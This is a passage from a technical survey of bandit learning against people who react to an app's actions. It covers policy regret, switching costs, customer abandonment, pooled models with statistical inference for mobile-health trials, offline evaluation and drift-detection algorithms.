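The error can go either way. The estimate is too high for "always A" and too low for silence. Silence gets 0.7 a round because every round is treated as starting just after a message, which a silent app would never have sent.

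Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) objected in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this baseline describes an impossible situation, in which the other side reacts to one sequence of actions while the learner secretly plays another. They pointed out that an algorithm can achieve low regret by earning more or, like one that always sends, by producing histories in which every alternative also does badly.

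Their replacement is policy regret. Write rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the reward in round t after the actions a₁ to aₜ. Ordinary regret against a fixed action y is

Σₜ [ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, y) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ],

while policy regret is

Σₜ [ rₜ(y, …, y, y) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ],

in each case for the y that makes the sum largest. The only difference is that policy regret rewrites the whole history. By this measure, always sending loses 0.1 a round, so its regret is linear. If rewards depend only on the current action, the two definitions agree.

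Slivkins calls the same idea counterfactual regret. He defends ordinary regret for cases where the learner's actions hardly affect the best action's total reward, but the message example is not such a case. Research on games, where opponents adapt by design, still uses policy regret. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls ordinary regret inadequate for such games and compares the learner with a fixed policy after the opponent has had time to settle into its response.

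### People who never forget

Arora and colleagues also proved that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T, against every possible pattern of reactions. For any learner, there is some action y that it picks first with a probability p above zero. From the second round on, a person could give a reward of 0 in every round if the first action was y, and 1 in every round if it was anything else, whatever the learner does later.

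With probability p, the learner loses all the reward from the second round on, which it would have collected by always using some other action. Policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), which is linear in T. With two actions, p is at least 1/2 for one of them. Ordinary regret is zero here because no action after the first round could have changed the rewards.

Someone who blocks an app for good after one unwelcome message comes close to this. Most people are less extreme. The theorem shows only that each learner fails with some possible person, so any guarantee has to rule out such people by assumption.

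The usual assumption is limited memory, meaning that the reward can depend only on the current action and the m actions before it. Both worked examples have m = 1. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead allows the reward to depend on the entire history, provided that the history's total effect stays within a budget of order √T. That might suit a person whose reactions fade over the months. It fits the second example poorly, because a drop of 0.3 can recur after every message.

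### Playing in batches

With limited memory, Arora and colleagues could convert an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the rounds into batches of length τ, longer than the memory m.
2. Let the bandit algorithm pick one action at the start of each batch, and repeat that action until the batch ends.
3. Give the algorithm a single number, the average reward over the batch.
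4. Let it update as if the whole batch had been one round.

After the first m rounds of a batch, the person remembers only the current action. The remaining rounds therefore show how the person would respond if the learner had always used that action, which is the information needed to measure policy regret.

Suppose the learner in the message example acts in batches of ten rounds, either sending a message in every round or staying silent throughout. After a silent batch, a batch of messages earns 1.2 once and 0.9 nine times, an average of 0.93, while another silent batch averages 1.00. After a batch of messages, more messages average 0.90 and silence averages 0.97. Silence is better by 0.07 in both cases, so an ordinary bandit algorithm will learn to choose it without recording any history. With batches of two rounds, sending would still look better, and with batches of three the two options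 tie.

Longer batches have a price, because they leave the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. If its ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the batched version is at most

τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's regret over T/τ decisions, each lasting τ rounds. The second term covers the m contaminated rounds at the start of each batch, and the third covers an unfinished batch at the end. If the algorithm has regret of order √J, the first term is of order √(Tτ), which grows with τ, while the second term shrinks. Setting τ to about T^(1/3) makes the first two terms both of order T^(2/3).

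At a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. Arora and colleagues give a bound for EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm that makes no assumption about how rewards change over time. With k actions, its main term is (m + 1)(7k log k)^(1/3) T^(2/3). For two actions, m = 1 and 900 rounds, this is about 400 units of reward. In the message example, always sending loses only 90, so the bound is too loose to show that batching would do better there, even though the direct calculation indicates that it would.

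Memory is also likely to last longer than one round. If a person takes two weeks to recover from a run of messages and the learner makes five decisions a day, m is 70. Batches must be longer than that, so at most twelve fit in six months.

### Why no method does much better

Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method could get back to √T. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved that none can. The paper studies a simple form of memory in which 1 is subtracted from the learner's reward each time it changes its action. One of its examples is a website whose users get annoyed when the content changes too often. The penalty depends only on the previous action, so m = 1, and any lower bound for this problem also holds for limited memory in general.

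The proof uses a problem in which one action is better than the others by a margin ε, of order T^(−1/3), while a much larger random drift moves the rewards of all actions up and down together. A person's mood could have this effect. Since the learner sees one reward at a time, it can't tell whether a high reward came from the better action or from the drift.

If the drift were independent from round to round, the learner could use each action for one long stretch, average out the noise and compare the results, with hardly any switches. Dekel and colleagues prevent this by making the drift in each round equal the drift in an earlier round plus fresh noise. Changing the last 1 in a round's binary number to 0 gives the earlier round, so round 180 (10110100) builds on round 176 (10110000). Some of these links are short and others span half the period. This pattern keeps the drift within bounds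 and means that the learner can identify the best action only by comparing rewards across a switch. Each switch provides only on the order of log T comparisons.

Detecting a margin of ε = T^(-1/3) takes roughly 1/ε² = T^(2/3) comparisons. If the learner makes that many switches, its switching costs total about T^(2/3). If it makes far fewer, it can't identify the best action and loses about ε a round, or εT = T^(2/3) in total. The best possible rate is therefore T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. If the learner could see what every action would have earned, the rate would be √T even with switching costs.

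*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) settles the exact rate for a fixed number of actions, which is (T/log T)^(2/3). Holding one action throughout each batch is therefore slightly suboptimal. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times at random moments within a batch and gives most weight to the rewards just before and just after a switch, because the drift has had the least time to change between them.

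That trick requires the switching cost to be a separate, known charge that does not alter the observed rewards. When a person's reaction carries over, the rounds just after a switch are the most misleading. Arora and colleagues suggest discarding the first m rounds of every batch when m is known. Gan's result improves on batching for switching costs, but it doesn't offer a better way to learn from someone still reacting to the last message.

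### Comparing with the best schedule

Batching also fails to find the best schedule in the first example. In batches of ten, A averages 0.36 after a batch of B and 0.30 after a batch of A, so the learner settles on B and earns 0.5. Its policy regret is low because B is the best single action, but alternating A and B would have earned 0.7.

Malik, Li and Singh (2022), in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, criticise the usual form of policy regret because it compares the learner only with constant actions. In one example, each of two actions has a loss of 1 if the learner also used it in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. Repeating one action for T rounds gives zero policy regret but a total loss of T − 1, while alternating gives no loss. They recommend complete policy regret, which compares the learner with the best of all possible action sequences.

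This benchmark is much harder to match. A learner could treat every possible recent history as a separate state, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the memory. With five comic series and a memory of ten rounds, there are nearly ten million. Malik and colleagues show that some problems are this hard. If a person responds only after one particular sequence of actions, as a combination lock does, the learner can do little except try different sequences.

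They avoid the explosion by assuming that an action's average reward depends only on how many of the last m rounds used it, counting the current one, a model they call a tallying bandit. Both worked examples fit this model with m = 2 once the rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Without noise, the learner can measure each action's reward at each count and then plan the best sequence, which is alternation in the first example and silence in the second. With noise, their algorithm has complete policy regret of order mK√T for K actions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

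Tallying bandits allow √T regret against a harder benchmark than the one that forced T^(2/3), because they have no outside drift, so the same counts always give the same average reward. The lower bound of Dekel and colleagues needs both memory and a drift that affects every action. A learner may have to deal with both when a person tires of messages and also has changing moods.

For a single person, even √T can be too slow. With a memory of 70 rounds, two actions and T = 900, mK√T is 4,200, far more than the total reward available. Malik and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on √(mKT), which is about 355 here before constants and logarithms. Learning fast enough to be useful requires stronger assumptions about how people tire and recover, such as that a few numbers describe the whole process.

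### Customers who leave for good

Businesses often lose customers permanently, a possibility that limited memory rules out. Schmit and Johari (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, consider a platform learning how many newsletters to send to someone who may unsubscribe for ever. Bastani, Harsha and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*, study the same risk for product recommendations and look for evidence of it in an airline's emails.

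The airline ran seven email campaigns in a year, each recommending the same discounted destinations to every customer in the sample of 130,510. From clicks in the first five campaigns, Bastani and colleagues estimated how relevant the sixth and seventh would be to each person. The relevance of the sixth email helped predict clicks on the seventh, even after they controlled for the seventh's own relevance (coefficient 0.06, standard error 0.01). In their model, one extra point of relevance in the sixth email raises the click rate on the seventh from about 2.6% to 2.8%.

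The coefficient for the seventh email's relevance was only 0.02. It would be odd if the sixth email mattered three times as much as the one the customer is reading. Perhaps the scores partly measure how willing each person is to click on anything the airline sends. Everyone received the same destinations, so all the differences in relevance come from differences between customers, and some of these may affect later clicks directly. Missing information about customers could therefore bias the estimate, although Bastani and colleagues argue that it can't because the airline chose the destinations in advance. They call the results "suggestive rather than definitive". An experiment that randomly varied the sixth email would give much stronger evidence.

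In this model, each customer has a minimum standard. If a recommendation falls below it, the customer leaves for good with probability p, and the platform earns nothing from them afterwards. Regret compares the platform with one that knew the customer's favourite product from the start, so it includes everything lost after a departure.

In this model, every algorithm has linear regret when averaged over customers. Suppose there are two products, and some new customers accept only the first while others accept only the second. Whichever product the platform recommends first, a fixed share of customers dislikes it, and a fraction p of them leaves. Their lost purchases grow in proportion to T. As in the proof by Arora and colleagues, the learner can't undo the first step that causes the damage. The platform may still serve other customers well.

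Ordinary bandit algorithms can do far worse than this. Bastani and colleagues prove that for some ranges of products, UCB and Thompson sampling eventually drive away every customer. To be sure which product is best, these algorithms have to keep trying ones the customer dislikes, and each attempt risks a departure. If p is 10%, only 12% of customers remain after twenty such attempts. A greedy algorithm, which never explores on purpose, can fail in the same way because noisy responses lead it to poor products.

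The first of these results depends on how long people stay away. If a poor recommendation makes a customer leave for no more than about √T rounds, linear regret is no longer inevitable. The walking app runs for 900 rounds, so √T is 30 rounds, or six days.

When customers do leave for good, Bastani and colleagues propose limiting exploration before it starts. Their Constrained Bandit algorithm uses data from existing customers to estimate what share of newcomers would accept each product. It then selects a set of widely acceptable products, all within a chosen distance γ of one another, and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on that set. A larger γ makes the set more likely to include the customer's favourite product, but also more likely to include one they find intolerable. In a simplified version of the problem, they prove regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for some fraction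 of customers. Customers with unusual tastes may find nothing they like in the set.

One test of the idea used simulated customers based on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with 200 films and up to 100 recommendations per person. When p was 1%, limiting the set made little difference. At 10%, customers stayed 1.8 times as long as under the standard algorithms, and at 100%, 2.3 times as long. In a separate simulation with invented products, updating the set after every few responses made customers leave sooner, because the updates reflected noise.

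These simulations assume that people leave in the way the model describes, but the ratings offer little support for that. Bastani and colleagues treated the 15% of users with the fewest ratings as people who had left because of poor recommendations. These users gave an average rating of 3.56, compared with 3.67 for everyone else. The reported p-value is about one in a hundred million, but a test could produce a value that small by treating each person's many ratings as independent. The reported standard errors for the two averages are 0.10 and 0.04, so the gap is only about one standard error and could easily be chance.

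## Correlated answers from one person: pooling and valid inference

Repeated feedback causes a statistical problem even when the learner's actions have no lasting effect on anyone. Suppose ten people rate 100 comics each, and a thousand other people rate one comic each. Both groups supply 1,000 ratings, but some people score generously and others harshly, so the first group's average depends heavily on which ten people took part.

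### What 1,000 ratings are worth

Treat each rating as the population average, plus the person's own lasting deviation from it, plus noise that is independent from round to round. Call the variance of the deviations σ_b² and the variance of the noise σ_e². Two ratings from the same person share a deviation, so their correlation is

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_e²).

If n people give m ratings each, the variance of the overall average is σ_b²/n + σ_e²/(nm). The noise averages out over all the ratings, but the deviations average out only over people. Compared with nm independent ratings, the variance is larger by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

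1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 ratings per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9. This means 1,000 ratings from ten people give about as precise an estimate of the population average as one rating from each of 92 people. The confidence interval should be √10.9, or about 3.3, times as wide as one that ignores the correlation. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the interval should be about ±0.20 instead of ±0.06.

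Collecting more ratings from the same people hardly helps. If the ten people gave 200 ratings each, the effective number would rise only from 92 to 96, and it could never exceed 100. Adding an eleventh person with 100 ratings instead would raise it from 92 to 101. In the comics experiment, widening the interval from ±0.27 to ±0.45 corresponds to a design effect of about 2.8. With ten ratings per person in each series, that implies a correlation of about 0.2.

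How much information is lost to correlation depends on the question. For learning about one person, 100 ratings from that person still count as 100. If everyone receives both actions, as in HeartSteps, differences in how generously people rate cancel out when the actions are compared, but differences in how people respond to the actions remain. If messages help some people and irritate others, a trial with 37 participants has sampled only 37 people's responses to messages, however many decision points each person supplies.

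If a bandit pools everyone's data and ignores differences between people, its uncertainty estimates shrink too quickly because it treats every round as coming from a new person. If the first ten users happen to love political cartoons, the learner may predict that everyone does and stop testing the alternatives.

### One model, many models or something in between

The simplest way to avoid this mistake is to give each person a separate model, but one person supplies little data. In the 90-day HeartSteps V2 trial, the app had at most 450 chances to send each person a suggestion. It could use only about 23% of them, or about 100 rounds, because at other times the person was already active, for example, or the phone was offline. A single model for everyone learns much faster, but it treats people with different needs alike.

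Partial pooling starts from the population average and moves towards the person's own average as their data accumulate. If the population average is known, the best estimate after k rounds with a person is

population average + [k / (k + σ_e²/σ_b²)] × (own average − population average).

Suppose messages lead to a walk 30% of the time on average, individual rates have a standard deviation of σ_b = 0.1, and the noise in a single response has a standard deviation of σ_e = 0.5. The ratio σ_e²/σ_b² is then 25. If a new user walks after three of the first five messages, their own average is 0.60, but it gets a weight of only 5/(5 + 25), and the estimate of their rate is 0.35. If they have walked after 60 of 100 messages, the weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.54.

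Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *IntelligentPooling*, built this idea into a Thompson sampler. They give each person i a weight vector

wᵢ = w_pop + uᵢ,

where everyone shares w_pop and uᵢ is the person's own deviation, called a random effect. The algorithm uses the data from all users each time it draws wᵢ, but one person's rewards affect the estimates for others only through w_pop.

The assumed spread of the uᵢ controls how much the algorithm pools, from one model for everyone when the spread is zero to a separate model for each person when it is unlimited. IntelligentPooling estimates the spread as it runs by choosing the value that makes the observed rewards most probable. With ten users, this estimate is rough because it rests on ten deviations.

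### Testing IntelligentPooling

Tomkins and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulator built from HeartSteps V1 data. Each simulated trial had 32 users, who joined over several weeks and stayed for ten weeks each. They ran 50 trials in each setting and report 26% lower regret than a state-of-the-art competitor. When all users responded alike, the single shared model did very well, as expected.

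In another setting, the users fell into two hidden groups. A walking suggestion was better in 75% of situations for group one and 25% for group two. In the remaining situations, a message about sitting less was better. The table shows how often each algorithm sent the walking suggestion.

| Algorithm | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 49% | 46% |
| One model per person | 65% | 49% |
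| Gang of Bandits | 57% | 35% |
| IntelligentPooling | 59% | 36% |

The researchers kept the probability of a walking suggestion between 0.1 and 0.8, so even an algorithm that knew the groups would have averaged about 63% and 28%. IntelligentPooling came fairly close. On this measure it was barely better than Gang of Bandits, an older method that shares data between similar users. But Gang of Bandits requires information about which users are similar, and the researchers had given it a partly accurate version, which IntelligentPooling did not have.

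The algorithm also ran in a ten-person pilot in HeartSteps V2, with access to data from ten earlier participants. Those participants had supplied only 107 data points when the first pooled user joined. After the pilot, the researchers fitted all three kinds of model to its data. The separate models' estimates had barely changed from their starting assumptions, while the partially pooled model's estimates had changed and still differed between people.

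The pilot shows that the algorithm can run in a live trial, but provides little evidence about whether it helps people. Step counts were more than twice as high after a suggestion as when none was sent (a difference of 0.82 on the log scale). But the algorithm chose when to send suggestions, so it may have picked moments when people would have walked more anyway. The pilot also had no group using another algorithm. Tomkins and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

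They also added a deviation for each point in the study, so the algorithm can apply what it learns about timing from earlier users to later ones. In a simulation where messages became harmful in week seven, this version sent messages at 30% of decisions in the first cohort's last week and 6% in the last cohort's. The messages' effect in this simulation declines with the number of weeks a person has taken part, regardless of how many messages they received. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can learn a time pattern that users share, but not that it can prevent fatigue by sending fewer messages.

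### RoME models only the difference a message makes

IntelligentPooling needs a correct linear model of the whole reward, including how much people walk when the app sends nothing, a baseline that depends on work, weather and much else. *RoME* (Huch, Golbus and colleagues, 2023) lets the baseline take almost any form and assumes a linear model only for the effect of acting. Each weight in that model is the sum of a shared part, a personal part and a part for the time in the study. A penalty on the squared difference between the weights of neighbouring users or times pulls their estimates closer together.

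To estimate the effect, RoME first trains a flexible prediction model f for the reward. Let p be the probability with which the app stayed silent. The algorithm then replaces each observed reward R with an estimate of the message's effect:

- after a message: f(message) − f(silence) + [R − f(message)] / (1 − p)
- after silence: f(message) − f(silence) − [R − f(silence)] / p

Suppose f predicts 0.35 with a message and 0.30 without, p is 0.5, and the person walks after a message. The estimate for that round is 0.05 + 0.65/0.5 = 1.35, which is too large to be a real effect. But the average over many rounds approaches the true effect even if f is wrong, because the app knows the probabilities it used. A better f makes the individual estimates vary less.

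In 50 simulated runs, each recruiting one more person at each of 200 stages, RoME did about as well as IntelligentPooling when all users were alike and had much lower regret when they differed. In the hardest setting, with a nonlinear baseline and effects that varied by person and time, RoME beat each competitor in at least 48 of the 50 runs. The researchers favoured IntelligentPooling by setting its variances close to their true values, but they also gave RoME information about which users were neighbours. RoME would gain less in a trial where nobody has that information.

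Huch and colleagues also used data from 108 participants in the Valentine Study, a cardiac rehabilitation trial, to estimate that RoME would have increased steps by 3.5%, or about 140 a day, compared with the trial's fixed randomization. RoME beat every competitor with a p-value of 0.01 or less, but those tests appear to compare bootstrap samples from the same 108 people. Drawing more samples would make the p-values smaller without adding any people. On data from a second trial, of medical interns, an older algorithm did about as well as RoME. RoME does not model how fatigue from messages builds up, a problem its developers leave to future work.

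### When one person's data decide another's treatment

Pooling creates a second kind of dependence. Suppose Anna ignores three messages on Monday, and the shared model updates so that Ben gets fewer messages on Tuesday. Ben's data now depend on Anna's, even if the two have never met.

This matters when researchers want to report how well the messages worked. The usual standard errors for repeated measurements come from sandwich estimators, which allow for any correlation within a person but assume that different people's data are independent. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, showed that these standard errors can be too small after a pooled trial. If the trial were run again with other people, the algorithm would learn something different and choose different messages, and the usual formula leaves out that source of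 variation.

Their correction adds it. For an estimate of a single number, such as the average effect of a message, the usual formula is built on the average over people of ψᵢ², where ψᵢ measures how strongly person i's data pull on the estimate. The corrected formula uses the average of

(ψᵢ + Σₜ Qₜφₜ,ᵢ)².

Here φₜ,ᵢ measures how strongly person i influenced what the algorithm had learned by round t, and Qₜ measures how much a small change in that learning would alter the final estimate. Anna therefore affects the estimate in two ways, through her own responses and through her influence on how the app treated Ben.

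If the researchers' model of the rewards is exactly right, Qₜ is zero and the two formulas agree in large trials. They differ when the estimated effect depends on how often the algorithm acted, for example because recent messages change people's responses and the model omits those messages.

Zhang and colleagues simulated this case, with 50 decisions per person and 2,000 repetitions of each trial. Rewards depended on the recent dose of messages, but both the algorithm and the final analysis ignored it. The table shows how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true value when the dose had a strong effect. A "sharp" algorithm changes its probabilities a lot in response to new data.

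| Algorithm | People | Usual intervals | Corrected intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 50 | 87% | 95% |
| Gentle | 500 | 86% | 95% |
| Sharp | 50 | 55% | 91% |
| Sharp | 500 | 46% | 95% |

Recruiting more people does not fix the usual confidence intervals. Their coverage was nearly right, at 93% to 94%, with a weaker dose effect and a gentle algorithm.

The correction requires the algorithm to keep trying every action with at least some minimum probability, and to change its probabilities smoothly as its estimates change. What it learns must also converge as the number of people grows. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring action, like LinUCB's, breaks the first two conditions.

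*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of current practice, lists inference after mixed-effects algorithms such as IntelligentPooling as an open problem. It also cites work showing that pooled Thompson sampling with a wrong reward model may never settle, so that even with unlimited users, one person's chance of getting a message could differ between runs of the trial.

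In *Counterfactual Inference in Sequential Experiments*, Dwivedi, Tian and colleagues (2022) estimate what each person would have done at each moment under each action. Their method allows almost any pooled algorithm. To estimate how Ben would have responded to a message on Tuesday, they look for people who got one that day and whose past responses to messages resembled his. The method assumes that a few hidden traits of people and moments explain the average outcomes, and that past treatments don't affect present outcomes. It therefore suits correlated answers but not people who tire of messages. The correction by Zhang and colleagues allows past treatments to have such effects, but it estimates population averages rather than individual responses like Ben's.

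### Testing a new policy on old data

Running a trial for every new algorithm is expensive, so developers often test algorithms on logs from an earlier one. The Yahoo! researchers had tested LinUCB in this way, with a method called replay. Li, Chu and colleagues (2011), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, analysed it in detail. It needs a log in which the system chose among K actions uniformly at random:

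1. Show the new algorithm the next context in the log and let it choose an action.
2. If its choice matches the logged action, give it the logged reward and let it learn.
3. If not, discard the event and leave the algorithm unchanged.
4. Continue until enough events have matched, then average their rewards.

On average, one event in K matches, so a test of T rounds uses about KT logged events. Li and colleagues proved that if the events are i.i.d., every possible history is exactly as likely in replay as in live use. Discarding an event is then harmless, because the next one is an independent draw from the same distribution.

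A person's log is different because the events that replay discards can still affect that person's later rewards. Suppose the messages in the earlier example, which raise the current reward by 0.2 and lower the next round's by 0.3, were assigned by coin flip. Replay tests an app that never sends by keeping only the silent rounds. Half of those rounds came just after a message, so they average 0.85, although the app would really average 1.00. An app that always sends averages 1.05 in replay but would really average 0.90. Replay therefore favors the worse app, and a longer log would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

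Even without carry-over, replay changes the data a personal learner receives. With two actions, it removes half of each person's rounds, so a bad week with 35 decisions gives the learner only about 17. Replay still estimates a fixed policy's average reward correctly, but the confidence interval must allow for correlation between rewards from the same person.

Off-policy methods for people who change over time use whole histories. Importance sampling gives more weight to logged sequences that the new policy would have been likely to produce. In the message example, matching the last two actions is enough. Rounds that end two silences in a row average 1.00 and rounds that end two messages in a row average 0.90, so the comparison identifies the right app. But only a quarter of the rounds match each policy. If people remembered the ten previous actions, only one round in 2,048 would match, so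 a 900-round log would contain fewer than one match on average.

A model of how the person's state responds to actions needs far less data, but its errors carry over into the estimate. Gazi and colleagues describe doubly robust methods, which combine the model with weighting and give a consistent estimate if either the model or the weights are correct. Most of these methods treat each person's whole history as independent of other people's, which is reasonable if the app learned separately for each person but not if it pooled their data.

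*When People Change their Mind* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2019) deals with drifting preferences by using only recent data. If a policy's value can change by at most k per round, an estimate from all t rounds can be biased by up to k(t − 1)/2, and one from the last τ rounds by up to k(τ − 1)/2. With k = 0.0002, using the last 100 rounds instead of all 900 cuts the maximum bias from 0.09 to 0.01 but triples the random error. This method does not help with the two message apps, because the last 100 rounds would give the same wrong ranking.

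According to Gazi and colleagues, researchers choosing an algorithm for their next trial mostly build a simulator from the last trial's data and test the candidates in it, as Tomkins's team did. They may build several versions, each with different assumptions about how the new users will differ from the old ones. Li and colleagues had recommended replay because simulators introduce modelling errors. But for people who tire and recover, a simulator can include the effects of earlier messages, and researchers can check whether their choice of algorithm depends on the assumed strength of those effects.

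## Treating the change as drift: forgetting old data and detecting shifts

The simplest way to handle changing rewards is to rely mainly on recent data. The learner assumes that the link from context and action to reward changes over time for unknown reasons, so it needs no theory of fatigue or memory. It can give old data less weight, keep only a window of recent rounds, or start again when the rewards seem to have changed.

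### Giving old data less weight

Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, adapted LinUCB in this way and called the result D-LinUCB. In round t it chooses the weights θ that minimise

Σₛ γ^(t−s) (rₛ − xₛᵀθ)²

plus the usual pull towards zero. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so a round's influence shrinks by the same percentage with every round that follows. The algorithm doesn't have to store the past, because it can multiply its running sums by γ before adding each new round.

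Suppose a message leads to a walk half the time for 100 rounds, and the rate then drops to 0.30. After 20 more rounds, the ordinary average is still 0.47. Discounting older rounds with γ = 0.95 gives the last 20 rounds 64% of the weight, and the estimate is 0.37.

A discounted average responds faster, but however long the learner runs, it is only as precise as a plain average of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) rounds, which is 39 here. If the noise in one response has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error never falls below 0.08, so the learner could never establish that a noon message raises the chance of a walk from 0.30 to 0.35. Setting γ to 0.995 lowers the long-run standard error to 0.025, but twenty messages after the drop the estimate would be 0.46, hardly better than the ordinary average.

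D-LinUCB's confidence bonus accounts for this uncertainty. When the learner stops taking an action, its information about that action fades and the action's bonus grows back, so the learner eventually tries it again. *Randomized Exploration for Non-Stationary Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2019) applies the same discounting to Thompson sampling, replacing the bonus with random draws around the discounted estimate.

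A sliding window gives full weight to the last τ rounds and ignores older ones. *Multiscale Non-stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2020) describes the LinUCB version, SW-LinUCB. Estimates from a window of 39 rounds are as noisy as those from discounting with γ = 0.95.

### Restarting after a change

If a person changes jobs but is otherwise predictable, the learner should discard its old data once and keep all the data it collects afterward. *Learning Contextual Bandits in a Non-stationary Environment* (Wu, Iyer and Wang, 2018) presents an algorithm for such sudden changes. It runs several LinUCB models and records each time a model's prediction error is larger than its confidence interval and the expected noise allow. Such large errors are rare while the person's preferences stay the same, so when a model makes them too often, the algorithm discards it and starts a new one.

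The algorithm in *Contextual-Bandit Based Personalized Recommendation with Time-Varying User Interests* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2020) checks each item separately for changes. It uses older data on an item to predict the rewards in a recent window. If the average prediction is too far off, it discards the item's older data and keeps only the window. When a reader loses interest in political cartoons, the learner can therefore discard its old data on those and keep its data on family strips. The paper considers changes with causes outside the learner, such as news events and growing up.

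### How much change a learner can afford

The usual measure of success in this work is dynamic regret,

Σₜ [ maxₐ μₜ(a | xₜ) − μₜ(aₜ | xₜ) ],

where μₜ gives the average rewards in round t. The benchmark switches whenever the best action changes. If rewards could change without limit in every round, past data would be useless, so every guarantee depends on how much they change.

One measure of change is the number of change points, the rounds at which the average rewards jump. Another is the variation budget Δ, which takes the largest change in any average reward between consecutive rounds and sums these changes over all rounds. If a message's success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and later returns to 0.5 while nothing else changes, Δ is 0.4 whether the rate moves in two sudden jumps (two change points) or gradually over months (possibly hundreds).

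Each measure gives a different regret rate. If there are L stable periods of equal length and the learner restarts at the start of each, learning adds regret of about √(T/L) per period, or √(LT) in total. If the change is gradual, the learner can restart every W rounds. Learning then adds about √W in each of T/W periods, or T/√W overall, and using data up to W rounds old adds about WΔ. These two amounts are equal when W = (T/Δ)^(2/3), which gives regret of order Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3). For the walking app, with T = 900 and Δ = 0.4, the learner would restart every 172 rounds, or about five weeks, and its regret would be about 69, ignoring constants.

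Wei and Luo (2021) note in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* that both rates are optimal. Russac and colleagues claimed the T^(2/3) rate for D-LinUCB, but their proof contained an error. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) repaired the proof without changing the algorithm, but obtained a weaker bound, which Wei and Luo give as Δ^(1/4)T^(3/4). In the walking example, this raises the figure from 69 to 131.

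### Adapting without knowing the amount of change

The best γ or window length depends on Δ, but the designer cannot know in advance how much a new user will change. Wei and Luo proposed the MASTER algorithm to remove the need to know Δ. MASTER starts copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm at random times, for short or long runs, and follows the active copy with the shortest run. Short runs are meant to reveal large changes quickly, and long runs to reveal small ones. If the rewards are inconsistent with the regret bounds for a stable environment, MASTER restarts. Wei and Luo stated that its regret matches the smaller of the two rates without requiring L or Δ in advance.

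In practice the tests almost never trigger. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) calculates that they are ineffective over horizons up to at least 1.24 billion rounds, so MASTER in effect restarts at random. *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum horizon for detection at 143 billion rounds, or about 78 million years at five decisions a day.

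*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) then identified an error in the proof. MASTER uses coin flips to decide when to start each copy. A central lemma considers only times before the next restart, but treats the flips as independent of that condition, even though they influence when a restart happens. Gerogiannis and colleagues doubt that there is an easy fix. They have an interest in criticising MASTER because they propose a rival method, but the limit on detection follows from MASTER's own thresholds. The result for contextual bandits doesn't depend on MASTER, because Wei and Luo credit a more specialised 2019 algorithm with reaching near-optimal dynamic regret without prior knowledge.

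All these rates assume that the learner sees a reward in every round. When the reward is a rating, asking for it can annoy people. Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, therefore limit the learner to B ratings in T rounds. They prove that, for a fixed number of actions, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of Δ^(1/3)T/B^(1/3). Asking in one round out of eight instead of every round doubles this lower bound. Their result doesn't account for how repeated requests change a person's answers.

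### Detecting changes in the rewards themselves

DAL, short for Detection Augmented Learning, looks for changes in average rewards directly. It works with any standard bandit algorithm:

1. In most rounds, follow the bandit algorithm.
2. At regular intervals, take each action from a chosen set once, even if the bandit algorithm would not.
3. After each of these forced rounds, test whether that action's average reward has changed.
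4. If it has, delete all the data and restart.

The forced rounds are necessary because a bandit that has settled on silence would never notice that messages had started to work again. One of the two tests tries every way of splitting an action's n rewards into an earlier and a later part. For a split after k rewards, it computes

k · kl(m₁, m) + (n − k) · kl(m₂, m),

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two parts, m is the overall average, and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It reports a change if the result reaches log(n^(3/2)/δ) for any split, where δ controls false alarms.

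If changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart, DAL's regret grows as √(LT), the same rate as if the learner had known when to restart. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL in simulations of 50,000 rounds with about 9, 76 or 660 expected changes, and it had lower regret than every competitor, including MASTER, discounting and sliding windows. It also did best on nine datasets, including news clicks, advertisements and clinical trial records.

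An extended version of the paper, *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026), shows that DAL can lose its advantage when rewards drift quickly. When rewards drifted a little in every round, a discounting algorithm called WeightUCB had 3.4 times DAL's regret in one reward model and 7.3 times in another. With larger steps, WeightUCB had lower regret in two of the three models tested, even though DAL had been ahead in both at first. Fast drift makes DAL's estimates inaccurate before it can detect the change and restart.

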